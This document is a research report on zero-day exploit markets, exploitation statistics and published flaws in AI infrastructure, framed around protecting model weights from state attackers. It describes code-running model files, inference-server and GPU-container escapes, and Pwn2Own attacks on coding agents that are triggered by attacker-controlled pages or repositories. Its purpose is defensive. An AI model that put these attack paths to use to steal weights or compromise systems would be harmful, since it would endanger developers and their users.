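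The case is better evidence about whether exploits stay with their intended buyers. On the day of the sentencing, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero and Zelenyuk for acquiring the eight tools. The Treasury said the company had resold them to "at least one unauthorized user", according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026). Williams had discovered that a South Korean broker was also reselling some of the code, but he kept supplying the Russian buyer, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. An exploit that Trenchant reserved for a few friendly governments may therefore have reached many other buyers.

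Williams could continue for so long partly because his employer, Trenchant, trusted him. It put him in charge of investigating a suspected leak, and a subordinate lost his job as a result. A company that keeps exploits secret faces much the same insider problem as one that keeps model weights secret.

### Whether AI has changed the price

AI models can now find flaws quickly, which might lower zero-day prices, but public price data do not yet show whether it has. Crowdfense's price list predates the strongest models, and a broker's advertised offers may change even if actual prices do not.

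Pesoli and colleagues decline to infer broker prices from the number of flaws that AI models find. They point out that a price also depends on how useful and scarce the exploit is, whether the sale is exclusive, what legal risks it carries and whether the buyer has a cheaper way in. Their cost model also separates a suspected flaw from a confirmed one:

cost per confirmed flaw = (cost of producing reports + cost of checking them) ÷ (number of reports × share that are genuine)

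Suppose 1,000 reports cost $10 each to produce and $100 each to check, and 5% describe real flaws. Each confirmed flaw then costs $2,200. If the reports became free to produce, the cost would fall only to $2,000, because checking accounts for most of it. AI could save much more if it also did the checking and built the exploit.

*What Is a Bug Worth?* argues that AI is making simple flaws cheap to find, so less capable software makers will face more zero-days than they can patch. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that finding flaws has not become a commodity, and cites a broker price of $9 million. AISLE sells AI security tools. Its figure matches the top of the range Crowdfense announced in 2024, so it is weak evidence of how newer AI models affect prices. Both papers could be right if simple flaws become cheaper while reliable exploit chains against phones stay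 expensive.

The increase in Google's bounty payments does not settle the question either, because Google may have received more reports, better reports or reports about more valuable products, and may also have raised its rewards.

### How the United States and China get their supply

DeSombre Bernsen interviewed about thirty people between December 2024 and March 2025, including company founders, researchers, and current and former officials. Many spoke anonymously, and many were her current or former colleagues. One was her husband, who runs a US defence research programme on automating exploit chains. She discloses the relationship, which is relevant because she recommends more research of that kind.

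Her interviewees said that an exploit for a widely used product can take six to 18 months of full-time work. The median in RAND's older collection was 22 days, but that excluded the time spent finding the flaw. Stronger defences, which often force researchers to build a chain of exploits, probably explain some of the remaining difference. Small companies struggle to survive such long gaps between sales. They also struggle to get the security clearances needed for American government contracts, so many sell through a larger contractor, which adds to the price.

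US agencies decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh the value of a patch against the flaw's use in spying, military operations or law enforcement. DeSombre Bernsen says that every flaw sold to the government goes through this process unless an agency gets a waiver for a pressing national security need. The process's 2017 charter also allows agreements with outside parties, including non-disclosure agreements, to limit what the government can reveal. A seller who insists on secrecy may therefore prevent the government from telling the software's maker about a flaw, even if officials would prefer a patch.

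China's government can learn of flaws without buying them. Under a rule that took effect in September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its own network product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. Many patches take longer than two days, so the government may know about a flaw before customers can protect themselves. The rule also bars people from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

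There are reasons to suspect that Chinese spies use the reports, though the rule alone does not show it. Before the rule existed, the Atlantic Council noted that an office of China's Ministry of State Security, which conducts foreign intelligence, runs a national vulnerability database. Most of the China specialists DeSombre Bernsen consulted thought that the government probably shares flaws among its agencies and contractors. She argues that the rule draws even companies with no hacking business into the state's supply of flaws.

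China also limits where its researchers can take their discoveries. A 2018 regulation largely stopped them from entering foreign hacking contests and required them to report flaws found in domestic contests to the police ministry. Local police bureaus can hire hacking companies directly, and one such company, i-Soon, listed more than fifty clients on its website. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees thought Chinese agencies worry less than American ones about being caught. Chinese agencies can therefore reuse an easily detected exploit or an n-day where a US agency might insist on a stealthy zero-day.

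The study is weaker evidence about China than about the United States. Uren (2025), in *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines*, praises the study's account of the American system but observes that its account of China mostly describes what Americans think happens there. The text of the 2021 rule is public, but outsiders mostly have to infer how officials use the reports.

### Market price and the cost of one more attack

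According to RAND's 2024 study of model theft, leading states' marginal cost, meaning the extra cost of one more attack, is far below the market price of the exploits they use. One more attack that needs a $500,000 exploit would therefore cost such a state far less than $500,000.

One reason is that an exploit can be reused. If a state buys one for $500,000 and uses it against 50 organisations, the purchase costs $10,000 per target. TrendAI describes campaigns that used a single exploit for network equipment against hundreds of victims. At Crowdfense's maximum of $100,000, an exploit used on 200 victims would cost $500 per victim.

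A leading state also already has researchers, testing equipment and experienced operators, and it pays for them whether or not it attacks a particular company. It may pay less than the market price for any exploits it buys. DeSombre Bernsen says that China's government uses its power as the dominant customer to keep prices down.

Each additional use of an exploit still has a cost, because it could expose the exploit. If an attack has a 1% chance of ruining an exploit worth $500,000, the expected loss is $5,000. A closely watched target might raise the chance to 20% and the expected loss to $100,000, which is one reason states may save their best exploits for the targets that matter most. Reuse also saves less money when a target runs unusual software, because an exploit for one developer's internal tools may never work anywhere else.

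A state can afford a large stock of exploits even at full market price. Fifty exploits at $500,000 each would cost $25 million, about the same as the $25.1 million in the NSA's 2013 budget for secret purchases of vulnerabilities. Training a leading model can cost many times that. A rich criminal group could also raise $25 million, but it might not find willing sellers or people able to use the exploits.

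## How attackers use zero-days: evidence from counts of detected attacks

Some criminals use zero-days. Charrier and colleagues, who track attackers for Google, linked nine of the 90 zero-days they counted in 2025 to groups seeking money. Security companies compile such counts from the break-ins they investigate, the attacks they detect and reports from others. These counts are the best public evidence of who uses zero-days and against which products, but they include only attacks that somebody noticed.

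### Google's count for 2025

Google counts only zero-days that attackers have used, so its figures omit any they hold but haven't used. The count was 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023, so the 2025 count was fairly ordinary.

The total counts flaws, not attacks or victims. An operation to spy on a single phone can add three to the total if it uses a chain of three flaws, while a flaw in Oracle's business software that an extortion group used against many organisations adds only one. The count for phones rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025, partly because several exploit chains used three or more flaws each and researchers recovered more chains in full.

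Forty-three of the 90 zero-days (48%) were in enterprise products, meaning software and equipment sold mainly to organisations. Both the number and the share were the highest Google had recorded. Twenty-one of the 43 were in security and networking products, nearly a quarter of the year's total. Operating systems for computers and phones had another 39, and browsers had fewer than a tenth of the total.

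Fourteen of the zero-days affected edge devices, such as firewalls, routers and the gateways that staff use to connect from home. These devices sit between an organisation's network and the internet, so an attacker can often reach them without tricking an employee. Most of them cannot run endpoint detection and response (EDR), the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. An intruder on a firewall may therefore leave little evidence for investigators, which is why Charrier and colleagues think 14 is too low. Many of the flaws in security and networking products are basic, such as a failure to check input or a user's permissions. That supports the view that exploits for this equipment are cheap because the flaws are easy to find.

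For the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to spyware companies and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. Groups linked to China used more than those linked to any other state, with at least 10 in 2025, up from five in 2024 but below the 12 in 2023. Google linked five to North Korea in 2024 and none in 2025. Just over half of the zero-days it attributed to state espionage groups were in edge devices and security appliances.

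Chinese groups also seem to share exploits more than they used to. Google sees several separate groups using the same flaw soon after its disclosure. In the past, only the best-resourced groups had zero-days, and they guarded them closely.

### BRICKSTORM and stolen source code

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor that suspected Chinese spies have installed in many organisations. Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that investigates break-ins for clients, describes how they used it in *M-Trends 2026* (2026). The intruders targeted virtualisation systems and often moved on to edge devices that EDR does not cover. They copied entire virtual machines, including domain controllers (the servers that check logins on a Windows network), and used credentials from the copies to pass as ordinary administrators. They went undetected for an average of 393 days.

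Spies who broke into some technology companies went after the companies' own intellectual property as well as their customers' data. Charrier and colleagues think the intellectual property may have included source code and internal development documents, which could help the spies find new flaws in the victim's products and use them in zero-day attacks on its customers. This is a possible motive, but Google does not name any zero-day that came from the stolen material.

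Source code would probably help the spies more by saving them time than by making new attacks possible, since most exploits in RAND's older collection were for closed-source products. Internal documents might help more if they describe weaknesses the company has found but not yet fixed. The security of an AI developer that relies on a firewall therefore depends partly on how well the firewall's maker protects its own files.

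### Google's figures for 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026, a period in which AI tools began to find many flaws. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Only about one in 431 flaws disclosed in 2026 was known to have been exploited, though attackers had had little time to use those disclosed in August.

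The average number of zero-days rose from eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports 22 in August alone. If the average of 11 is exact, the other seven months had about 9.4 each, only slightly more than in 2025. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) cites Google's warning that software makers' release schedules and bursts of attacker activity can easily change monthly counts this small. One month is not enough to show whether zero-day attacks have started to increase.

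N-days account for most of the growth in exploitation. The number of exploited flaws rose from 10.5 a month to about 18, and zero-days made up only three of the additional 7.5. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may find it easier to have a language model analyse patches than to look for a new flaw (Greig, 2026, *Google*). In 2025, attackers exploited 28 flaws that Google rates high-risk, meaning that an exploit would be reliable and have serious effects. In the first eight months of 2026, they exploited 75.

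Two cases from 2026 show how little time defenders may have to install a patch. An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure, and five more did so within seven. In August, attackers targeted two newly disclosed flaws in the print-management program PaperCut. Within four days they had apparently used a language model to write and test an exploit, choose targets and attack on a large scale, according to Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026).

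Google also compared flaws that AI had probably found with all the others. Half of the AI-found flaws allowed remote code execution, compared with 26% of the rest. Google rated 58% of the AI-found flaws medium-risk and 39% low-risk, compared with 28% and 69% of the rest, which leaves about 3% of each group above medium. Google thinks the groups differ largely because researchers often point AI tools at important infrastructure. The public data also miss many AI-found flaws, because CVE entries have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix their own services without requesting an entry.

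Google counted 2,076 flaws in AI-related software, more than 1,500 of them disclosed in 2026. Of the 2026 flaws, 782 were in orchestration frameworks, which connect models to tools and data, and 212 were in software that runs models for users. Nearly a quarter of those 212 involved an interface that requires no login or let an attacker make the server send requests on their behalf. Such flaws can let an outsider copy model checkpoints. Google had confirmed that attackers exploited only a few of the 2,076 flaws and had seen no zero-day attacks on AI infrastructure by September 2026.

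### Why VulnCheck counts more attacks

VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, recorded 495 of them in the first half of 2026, more than three times the 141 that Google counted over a longer period. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) includes any flaw for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in that half-year, even if the flaw was years old. Google counted only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited within its period.

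| | Google Threat Intelligence Group | VulnCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January–August 2026 | January–June 2026 |
| Exploited flaws | 141 | 495 |
| Age of the flaws | Disclosed in the same period | Any age |
| Early exploitation | 11 a month before a patch was public | 19 a month on or before the day of the CVE entry |
| Exploited flaws as a share of new disclosures | 0.23% | 1.4% |

Of VulnCheck's 495 flaws, 148 had been public for more than a year when evidence of attacks appeared. A third were in website content management systems, mainly WordPress plug-ins. WordPress security companies were among the sources that most often reported attacks first, so VulnCheck hears about many attacks on small websites.

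Zero-days also seem more common in Google's data than in VulnCheck's because Google's method leaves out old flaws that attackers have only recently started to use. Zero-days make up about 60% of the exploited flaws in Google's 2026 figures (11 of 18 a month). In VulnCheck's data, 23% of exploited flaws had evidence of exploitation on or before the day their CVE entry appeared, down from 29% in 2025.

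VulnCheck's 23% is a rough measure of zero-days, because a patch and a CVE entry may not appear on the same day. SonicWall, which makes remote-access appliances, fixed one flaw in March 2024 without publishing a CVE entry. Any later attack exploited a flaw that already had a patch, but VulnCheck's method could still count it as early exploitation.

Estimates of how quickly attackers exploit flaws vary for similar reasons. VulnCheck's median time from a CVE entry to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Mandiant estimates that attacks began an average of seven days before the patch or disclosure, according to Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026). VulnCheck's median is much longer because it includes flaws that attackers first used years after publication.

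VulnCheck also looked at 1,061 flaws found with AI's help and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. It compares this with its overall rate of 1.4% and concludes that AI-found flaws are no more likely to be exploited than others. However, VulnCheck calculated the 1.4% by dividing the number of exploited flaws of any age by the number of newly published ones. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, or about 0.6% of the flaws published in that half-year. By that measure, attackers seem to exploit AI-found flaws more often than others, but 14 cases are too few to be sure. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) adds that the main AI bug-hunting programmes started only in April and May, so the half-year's figures reflect little of their effect.

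### Zero-days compared with stolen passwords and unpatched flaws

Many security specialists think most organisations should worry about zero-days only after they have dealt with passwords and patches. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* has some of the best data on this, covering more than 22,000 breaches, mostly from late 2024 to late 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 31% of cases, by phishing in 16% and by abusing credentials in 13%. Mandiant's investigations in 2025 gave similar results, with exploits at 32%, voice phishing at 11% and stolen credentials at 9%.

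Exploits now lead both lists, but neither separates zero-days from n-days. If the zero-day share of Verizon's exploit cases matched VulnCheck's 23%, about 7% of breaches would have started with a zero-day. This is a rough guess, because some flaws cause many more breaches than others.

Slow patching explains much of the rest. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Verizon's researchers blame the patching backlog more than attackers' use of AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026).

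Prompt patching would prevent many attacks. For 304 of VulnCheck's 495 flaws (61%), the first evidence of exploitation appeared more than a month after the CVE entry. Patching can also stop some attacks that include a zero-day. Late in 2025, Google obtained an exploit chain for SonicWall appliances in which only the last step was a zero-day. The earlier steps used flaws that SonicWall had already patched, so an up-to-date appliance would have blocked the chain in the form Google saw in use.

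Security Point Break (2026) reports that credential abuse, which includes the use of stolen passwords, fell in Verizon's data partly because Verizon moved pretexting, in which an attacker deceives someone with an invented story, into its own category. Counts of entry routes also exclude stolen passwords used after the initial break-in, such as those the BRICKSTORM intruders relied on to move around.

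Zero-days also caused more harm in 2025 than a count of flaws suggests. The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers use most often, in products from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, all seem to have begun as zero-days. At least four groups probably used the SAP flaw before its patch in April 2025, and six more used it afterwards. Patching on the first day protected a customer from the six later groups, but one of the earlier groups may already have been inside the network. The 7% estimate could therefore be well below the true share of breaches.

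### Attacks that nobody counts

All of these figures are based only on attacks that were detected. If investigators caught half of the zero-days that attackers used in 2025, the true number was about 180, and if they caught one in ten, it was about 900. Nobody knows the real share, and it probably differs a lot between attackers.

Criminals who want a ransom have to reveal themselves eventually. In 14% of Mandiant's cases, the victim learned of the break-in from the attacker. In another 34%, an outsider such as the police or a security company told the victim, so almost half of the victims had not found the intruder themselves. The median intrusion lasted 14 days before detection, but 122 days for espionage. These figures cover only intrusions that somebody found.

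Investigators who discover an espionage intrusion may never learn how the attacker got in. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, while the average BRICKSTORM intrusion lasted 393 days. Some intruders also erase login records or delete their malware from disk once it is running in memory. Mandiant's 32% figure for exploits includes only cases in which it could identify how the attacker got in, so it is more likely to exclude long espionage cases.

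VulnCheck's methods can miss a different kind of attack, one aimed at a single target. The company runs real but vulnerable machines as decoys, which recorded attacks using 61 of the 495 flaws. Decoys are good at detecting attackers who scan the whole internet, but a state that uses an exploit against one chosen company would have no reason to touch them. VulnCheck learned of most of the other flaws from outside reports, which also depend on someone noticing an attack.

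Poor visibility also makes trends hard to interpret. Google's counts of browser zero-days have fallen. Charrier and colleagues credit stronger browser defences, but they also think attackers have become better at hiding. The small rise in zero-days during 2026 is also ambiguous. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that either AI models cannot yet find many important zero-days, or states and brokers are finding them and keeping them secret. He thinks the second explanation is less likely because so many researchers are looking. The first is hard to reconcile with VulnCheck's data, which include 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help by the middle of 2026. Defenders may be reporting most of what AI finds before attackers use it.

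Some attacks may go undetected, but that does not mean many do. RAND's collection shows that a capable group can keep dozens of flaws secret for years, but it contains little about how often anyone used them. An attacker also has good reason to save a zero-day when a stolen password would work.

### What the counts mean for an AI company

The breach statistics mostly cover attacks by criminals. Verizon found a financial motive in 98% of breaches at financial companies and 99% in healthcare, and an espionage motive in 3% and 2%, respectively. Espionage was more common in manufacturing (15%) and education (21%). A criminal who finds one company well patched can move on to another, but a state that wants a particular company's model weights cannot get them elsewhere. The state therefore has more reason to keep trying and to use a zero-day.

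Better basic security also raises the share of break-ins that start with a zero-day. Suppose seven of every 100 successful break-ins at a typical company start with one, in line with the rough estimate above. If the company blocks 90% of the other 93, about 16 break-ins remain, and zero-days account for seven of them, or 43%. The company is much safer, but further work on passwords and patches can address only the other nine.

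The counts give better evidence of where such an attack might begin. Edge and security devices made up 14% of exploited flaws in Google's 2026 figures, and VulnCheck's share for network edge devices was almost the same. Known state espionage groups favour these devices more strongly than attackers overall do. An AI company therefore has good reason to plan for an intruder who already controls its firewall or virtualisation system, and to keep logs for longer than a year.

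The counts don't measure how many zero-days a state could use against that company. Google linked at least 10 zero-days to Chinese espionage groups in 2025, which is the minimum those groups used across all their victims. A state with 50 zero-days could have the same count if it used only a few or if investigators missed most of the ones it used.

Google found no zero-day attacks on AI infrastructure, but this is only limited reassurance. Many AI servers accept requests without a login, so attackers often have easier ways in. A state that did use a zero-day against a leading developer would probably use it sparingly, and the attack would be counted only if the victim noticed and reported it.

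## Weak points in AI software and hardware: evidence from security research

Security researchers have found ways into nearly every layer of AI infrastructure: model files, the software that serves models and allocates machines, and the chips. They work on test systems and report the flaws to the makers, so their results show what an attacker could do but not how often such attacks happen.

### Model files that run code

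Some model file formats can carry instructions, although a model file should contain only numbers. The best known is pickle, which Python programmers use to save and reload almost any object. A pickle file lists the steps for rebuilding the object, and a step can call other functions on the machine, including ones that start programs. Loading a doctored file therefore runs the attacker's code with the user's permissions. On a research cluster, those permissions might cover every stored checkpoint.

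PyTorch, the library that most developers use to train models, has a restricted loading mode that accepts only a short list of safe operations. Version 2.6, released in January 2025, made this mode the default and fixed a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, that let a crafted file run code even in restricted mode. A year later, version 2.10 fixed another flaw in the mode, CVE-2026-24747, that let a crafted file corrupt memory. Developers who had followed the standard advice to load models in restricted mode were still exposed until they updated.

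Some newer formats store weights without any instructions, but a model usually comes in a folder that also holds settings and sometimes program files. Two 2026 flaws in Docker Model Runner, which runs models on a developer's own computer, arose from these extra files. According to *CVE-2026-5843* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, a model's settings could name a Python file in the same folder, and the Mac version would run it without asking the user. GCVE (2026), another vulnerability catalogue, describes a second component that always trusted code shipped with a model. Neither component ran in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can access.

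Any container on Docker's internal network could make the runner download and use a malicious model, even if the developer had not chosen it. Code that Docker was supposed to isolate could therefore escape onto the developer's computer with the user's access.

### Inference servers and copied code

Inference servers read input from strangers, so outsiders can reach any flaw in how the server handles a request. vLLM, a popular open-source server, had such a problem in its image and video support (CVE-2026-22778). A broken image produced an error message that revealed a memory address. A crafted video could then make the decoder write outside the memory set aside for it. Together, the two flaws could let an outsider remotely run code on a server whose model accepted video.

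An attacker who controls that process is very close to gaining access to the weights, because the server has to hold them in usable form. The decoding flaw was in a copy of the video software FFmpeg included in OpenCV, an image library that vLLM used. vLLM's maintainers fixed the problem in version 0.14.1 in early 2026.

An older finding, reported by the cloud security company Wiz in August 2025, also began with an error message. The message, from NVIDIA's Triton server, revealed the name of a private memory area used by one of Triton's components. Triton let users share data with it through memory areas that they specified by name, but it did not check whether a name belonged to one of its own private areas. An outsider could therefore use the leaked name to read and change Triton's internal data, and eventually to run code. Wiz warned that an attacker could steal models, read users' data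 or alter the model's answers. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in release 25.07.

Some flaws spread because programmers copy code between projects. When a model is split across many GPUs, the processes running it exchange messages. Meta's Llama Stack used pickle to unpack these messages, so anyone who could send one could run code. Meta switched to a safer format in October 2024. The security company Oligo later found nearly the same mistake in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang, Modular's Max Server and a Microsoft research project called Sarathi-Serve. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ, after ZeroMQ, the messaging library involved. One SGLang file contains a comment noting that its code was adapted from vLLM.

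When Oligo published its findings in November 2025, NVIDIA and Modular had fixed their versions, and vLLM had switched its default to a newer engine without the flaw. SGLang's fix was incomplete, and Sarathi-Serve had none. These flaws are usually harder to reach than the vLLM video flaw, because a well-run cluster does not expose its internal messages to the internet. To exploit vLLM's version, an attacker generally had to be inside the cluster already, and the flaw would then help them move from one machine to many.

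A server can also be unsafe because it accepts commands without checking who sent them. Before version 1.0.16, Docker Model Runner let any program that could reach it change the inference server's settings without a login. NVD's *CVE-2026-28400 Detail* explains that an attacker could use one setting to overwrite files, including the virtual disk on which Docker Desktop keeps its data. This could destroy a developer's work, though it would not give the attacker a copy of a model.

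### Schedulers that trust the network

A cluster scheduler runs users' code and decides which machine handles each job. If it has no login, anyone who can reach it can remotely run code on the cluster. Ray, an open-source system that OpenAI has used to train large models, had no login for years. Researchers reported this in 2023, and it was assigned CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, argued that this was not a vulnerability, because its documentation told customers to run Ray only on a tightly controlled network.

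Anyscale's argument was reasonable, since many systems inside a data centre rely on the network around them for protection. But the design provides no second barrier if an administrator misconfigures the network or an intruder gets inside it. Criminals have since taken over Ray clusters that their owners left open to the internet.

A later flaw, CVE-2025-62593, could let an outsider reach Ray on a network that looked private. Many developers run a copy of Ray on their own computers for testing. If one of them visited a malicious website in Firefox or Safari, the site could use the browser to send jobs to the local copy. Ray was designed to block requests from browsers, but it identified them by a label that these two browsers allowed a website to change. Ray 2.52 fixed the flaw in late 2025. It also introduced logins based on a secret token, which administrators had to turn on themselves.

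### Containers that share GPUs

Cloud companies often put several customers' containers on one server. A container normally needs extra software to use a GPU, and on NVIDIA hardware that is usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. Part of the toolkit runs outside the container with full control of the server. A customer who can influence that part may be able to take over the server and read other customers' models and data.

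In 2025, Wiz found a container escape flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. The privileged part of the toolkit accepted some settings from the container image, which the customer writes. Wiz exploited the flaw with a three-line image file and estimated that 37% of cloud environments had a vulnerable version. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8. Wiz had reported a different escape in 2024, and NVIDIA's first patch for that one was incomplete.

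Researchers broke the toolkit again at the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin in May 2026, where two of three attempts succeeded. One of the two exploits relied on a use-after-free flaw, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) notes that an attacker would first need some access to a container. This requirement is a real obstacle at a company that runs only its own code, but an attacker could rent a container from a cloud company.

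Docker's newer AI features have needed similar fixes. In July 2026, Zero Day Initiative's *Docker Desktop for macOS Inference Server Permissive Allow List Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) described a way out of the sandbox around the inference server on Macs. The sandbox's rules allowed too much, and Docker corrected them in an update. For an AI developer, these Mac flaws mainly put staff laptops at risk, whereas the NVIDIA toolkit runs on the GPU servers themselves.

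### GPU drivers and memory

The GPU driver sits below the containers and runs in the operating system's kernel, so a flaw in it can let an ordinary program take control of the machine. In October 2025, the French security company Quarkslab described two flaws in NVIDIA's open-source Linux driver that an unprivileged program could use to read and write kernel memory. NVIDIA fixed both in that month's update.

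The GPU also has its own memory, and programs that take turns on one GPU may leave data behind. The security company Trail of Bits published an example, LeftoverLocals, in January 2024. Some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear a small, fast area called local memory when one program finished, so the next program could read what remained. On one AMD card, the researchers recovered about 181 megabytes during each answer from a seven-billion-parameter model, enough to reconstruct the answer accurately.

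The makers responded with driver changes, firmware updates and newer chips. Trail of Bits did not find the flaw in NVIDIA's GPUs, so most large AI clusters were never exposed to it. The leaked data was also more useful for spying on users than for stealing a model, because local memory holds only small pieces of the weights at a time.

Newer research has concentrated on altering data in GPU memory. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that electrical interference flips bits in the rows beside them. A team at the University of Toronto showed in 2025 that this works on an NVIDIA A6000 card. The team cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit. The team's 2026 attack, GPUBreach, flipped bits in the tables that control which program may use which part of GPU memory. It then exploited flaws in NVIDIA's driver to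 take control of the whole computer.

Error-correcting memory, which detects and repairs single flipped bits, blocks the 2025 attack but slows the card somewhat. The team found no flips on NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre chip with a different type of memory. Rowhammer is a proven danger for shared workstation cards, but the Toronto results do not show that it works on the accelerators that train the largest models.

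### Server management chips

The management controller beneath a server's operating system is an especially useful place for an intruder to hide. In March 2025, the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a vulnerability in MegaRAC, the controller firmware that AMI supplies to many server makers. The firmware decided whether to require a login partly by checking information in the request, which an attacker could forge. Anyone who could reach the controller over the network could therefore become its administrator without a password, then install malicious firmware, switch the server off or damage it so that it would no longer start.

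AMI released a patch that month, but most customers could not install it straight away. Each server maker first had to build the patch into its own firmware, and each data centre then had to update its machines, often with some downtime. In June 2025, the US government added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. It was the first management controller flaw in the catalogue.

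Fixes at this layer can also fail. In January 2025, Supermicro, which makes many AI servers, patched a flaw that let an administrator install unapproved firmware. In September, the security company Binarly reported that it had bypassed the patch and found a related flaw, and Supermicro had to issue more updates. An attacker first needed administrator access to the controller, which a flaw like the one in MegaRAC can provide.

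### AI products at Pwn2Own

Most of these findings come from researchers who chose one product and studied it for as long as they liked. The Pwn2Own contests allow a rough comparison between products, because contestants attack AI software and ordinary software at the same event, under a time limit. The organisers pay the full prize for new flaws and less for a "collision", which is a flaw that the maker or an earlier contestant already knew about.

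AI products first appeared as targets at Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2025. The six targets were the databases Chroma, Redis and Postgres pgvector, the model servers Ollama and Triton, and the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. According to Trend Micro, contestants had to run code of their choice, so tricking a model into a bad answer was not enough. The daily results in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Childs, 2025) list ten attempts on AI products. Four were full wins, four were collisions and two failed, and the prizes came to $180,000. The full wins were against Chroma, Redis, Triton and the Container Toolkit. Wiz later publicised the flaw used against the Container Toolkit.

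Seven of the ten attempts were against Triton. The only full win against it needed a chain of four flaws. All four collisions involved flaws that NVIDIA knew about but had not yet patched, so users could not have protected themselves from those flaws by updating. Childs reported at the close of the contest that AI products accounted for seven of its 28 zero-days.

The list of AI targets grew to 13 in Berlin in May 2026, and contestants attempted ten of them. The table totals the results Childs published over the three days. "Partly known" means a team combined new flaws with known ones.

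| Category | Attempts | Full wins | Partly known | Collisions | Failures | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents (Codex, Cursor, Anthropic's Claude tools) | 11 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | $205,000 |
| Model servers and gateways (LiteLLM, LM Studio, Ollama) | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | $153,750 |
| NVIDIA software (Container Toolkit, Megatron Bridge) | 7 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | $117,500 |
| AI databases (Chroma, Oracle Autonomous AI Database) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $20,000 |
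| Total | 26 | 14 | 2 | 7 | 3 | $496,250 |

AI products accounted for 38% of the $1,298,250 in prizes. Nobody attempted pgvector, Llama.cpp or NVIDIA's Dynamo, but that is only weak evidence of how secure they are, because contestants have to choose where to spend weeks of work and some entrants withdraw.

Coding agents were new to the Pwn2Own Berlin contest in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* (2026) quotes the rule that the agent had to encounter something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or a code repository, during a common task. A successful attack would give an outsider initial access to a programmer's computer without a flaw in the browser or email program. Trend Micro traces the flaws in all three products to similar causes: the agents use older developer tools that can do far more than the task requires, and they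 ask users to approve risks those users may not be able to judge.

Many Ollama servers on the internet already let strangers use their models for free, but the contest exploit would also have given attackers access to the computer running the server. An exploit for Chroma, a database that companies often use to supply a model with internal information, could do the same and also expose the stored documents. Contestants exploited three different new flaws in Megatron Bridge, which converts models from one format to another. One was a path traversal, in which a program reads or writes files outside the folder it is supposed to use.

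The makers had 90 days to release patches before the organisers would publish the flaws, and the next contest followed soon after. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026) lists five attempts on AI products for the first day, 6 October, including two on LiteLLM. Muncaster's *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (2026) reports successful exploits of LiteLLM, Codex and Oracle's database. LiteLLM and Codex had also been exploited in May, when the only attempt on Oracle's database failed. The whole contest produced 98 flaws and $1,262,000 in prizes, according to Heute's *Hacker knacken Handys und kassieren 1,2 Millionen*, but most of the entries were for phones, printers and other devices.

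### Whether AI software is unusually insecure

Many security researchers believe that AI infrastructure is less secure than other software. They argue that developers write it in a hurry, build it on long chains of other people's code and run it on firmware that few outsiders have checked. The 2026 Berlin results offer only weak support for this view. On stage, 23 of the 26 attempts on AI products succeeded (88%), compared with 13 of the 18 on everything else (72%), but four more failures among the AI attempts would have nearly erased the difference. Contestants also choose their own targets and prepare for them, so success rates partly measure preparation.

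AI products and other targets differed more in their rate of collisions, which are exploits that use at least one known flaw. Nine of the 23 working exploits against AI products were collisions, compared with one of the 13 against other targets. All four attempts on Anthropic's tools were collisions, while five teams each broke Windows 11 with a different set of new flaws. Flaws in AI products may be so easy to find that everyone finds the same ones, or the Anthropic tools may have had only a few exploitable flaws and Windows many. The contest results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

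Raw counts of flaws are even less helpful. Google's count for AI-related software rose steeply in 2026, but so did disclosures for software of every kind. Attempts on AI products at the Berlin contest went from 10 to 26 in a year. With that many more people looking for flaws, the count will rise even if the software is getting better.

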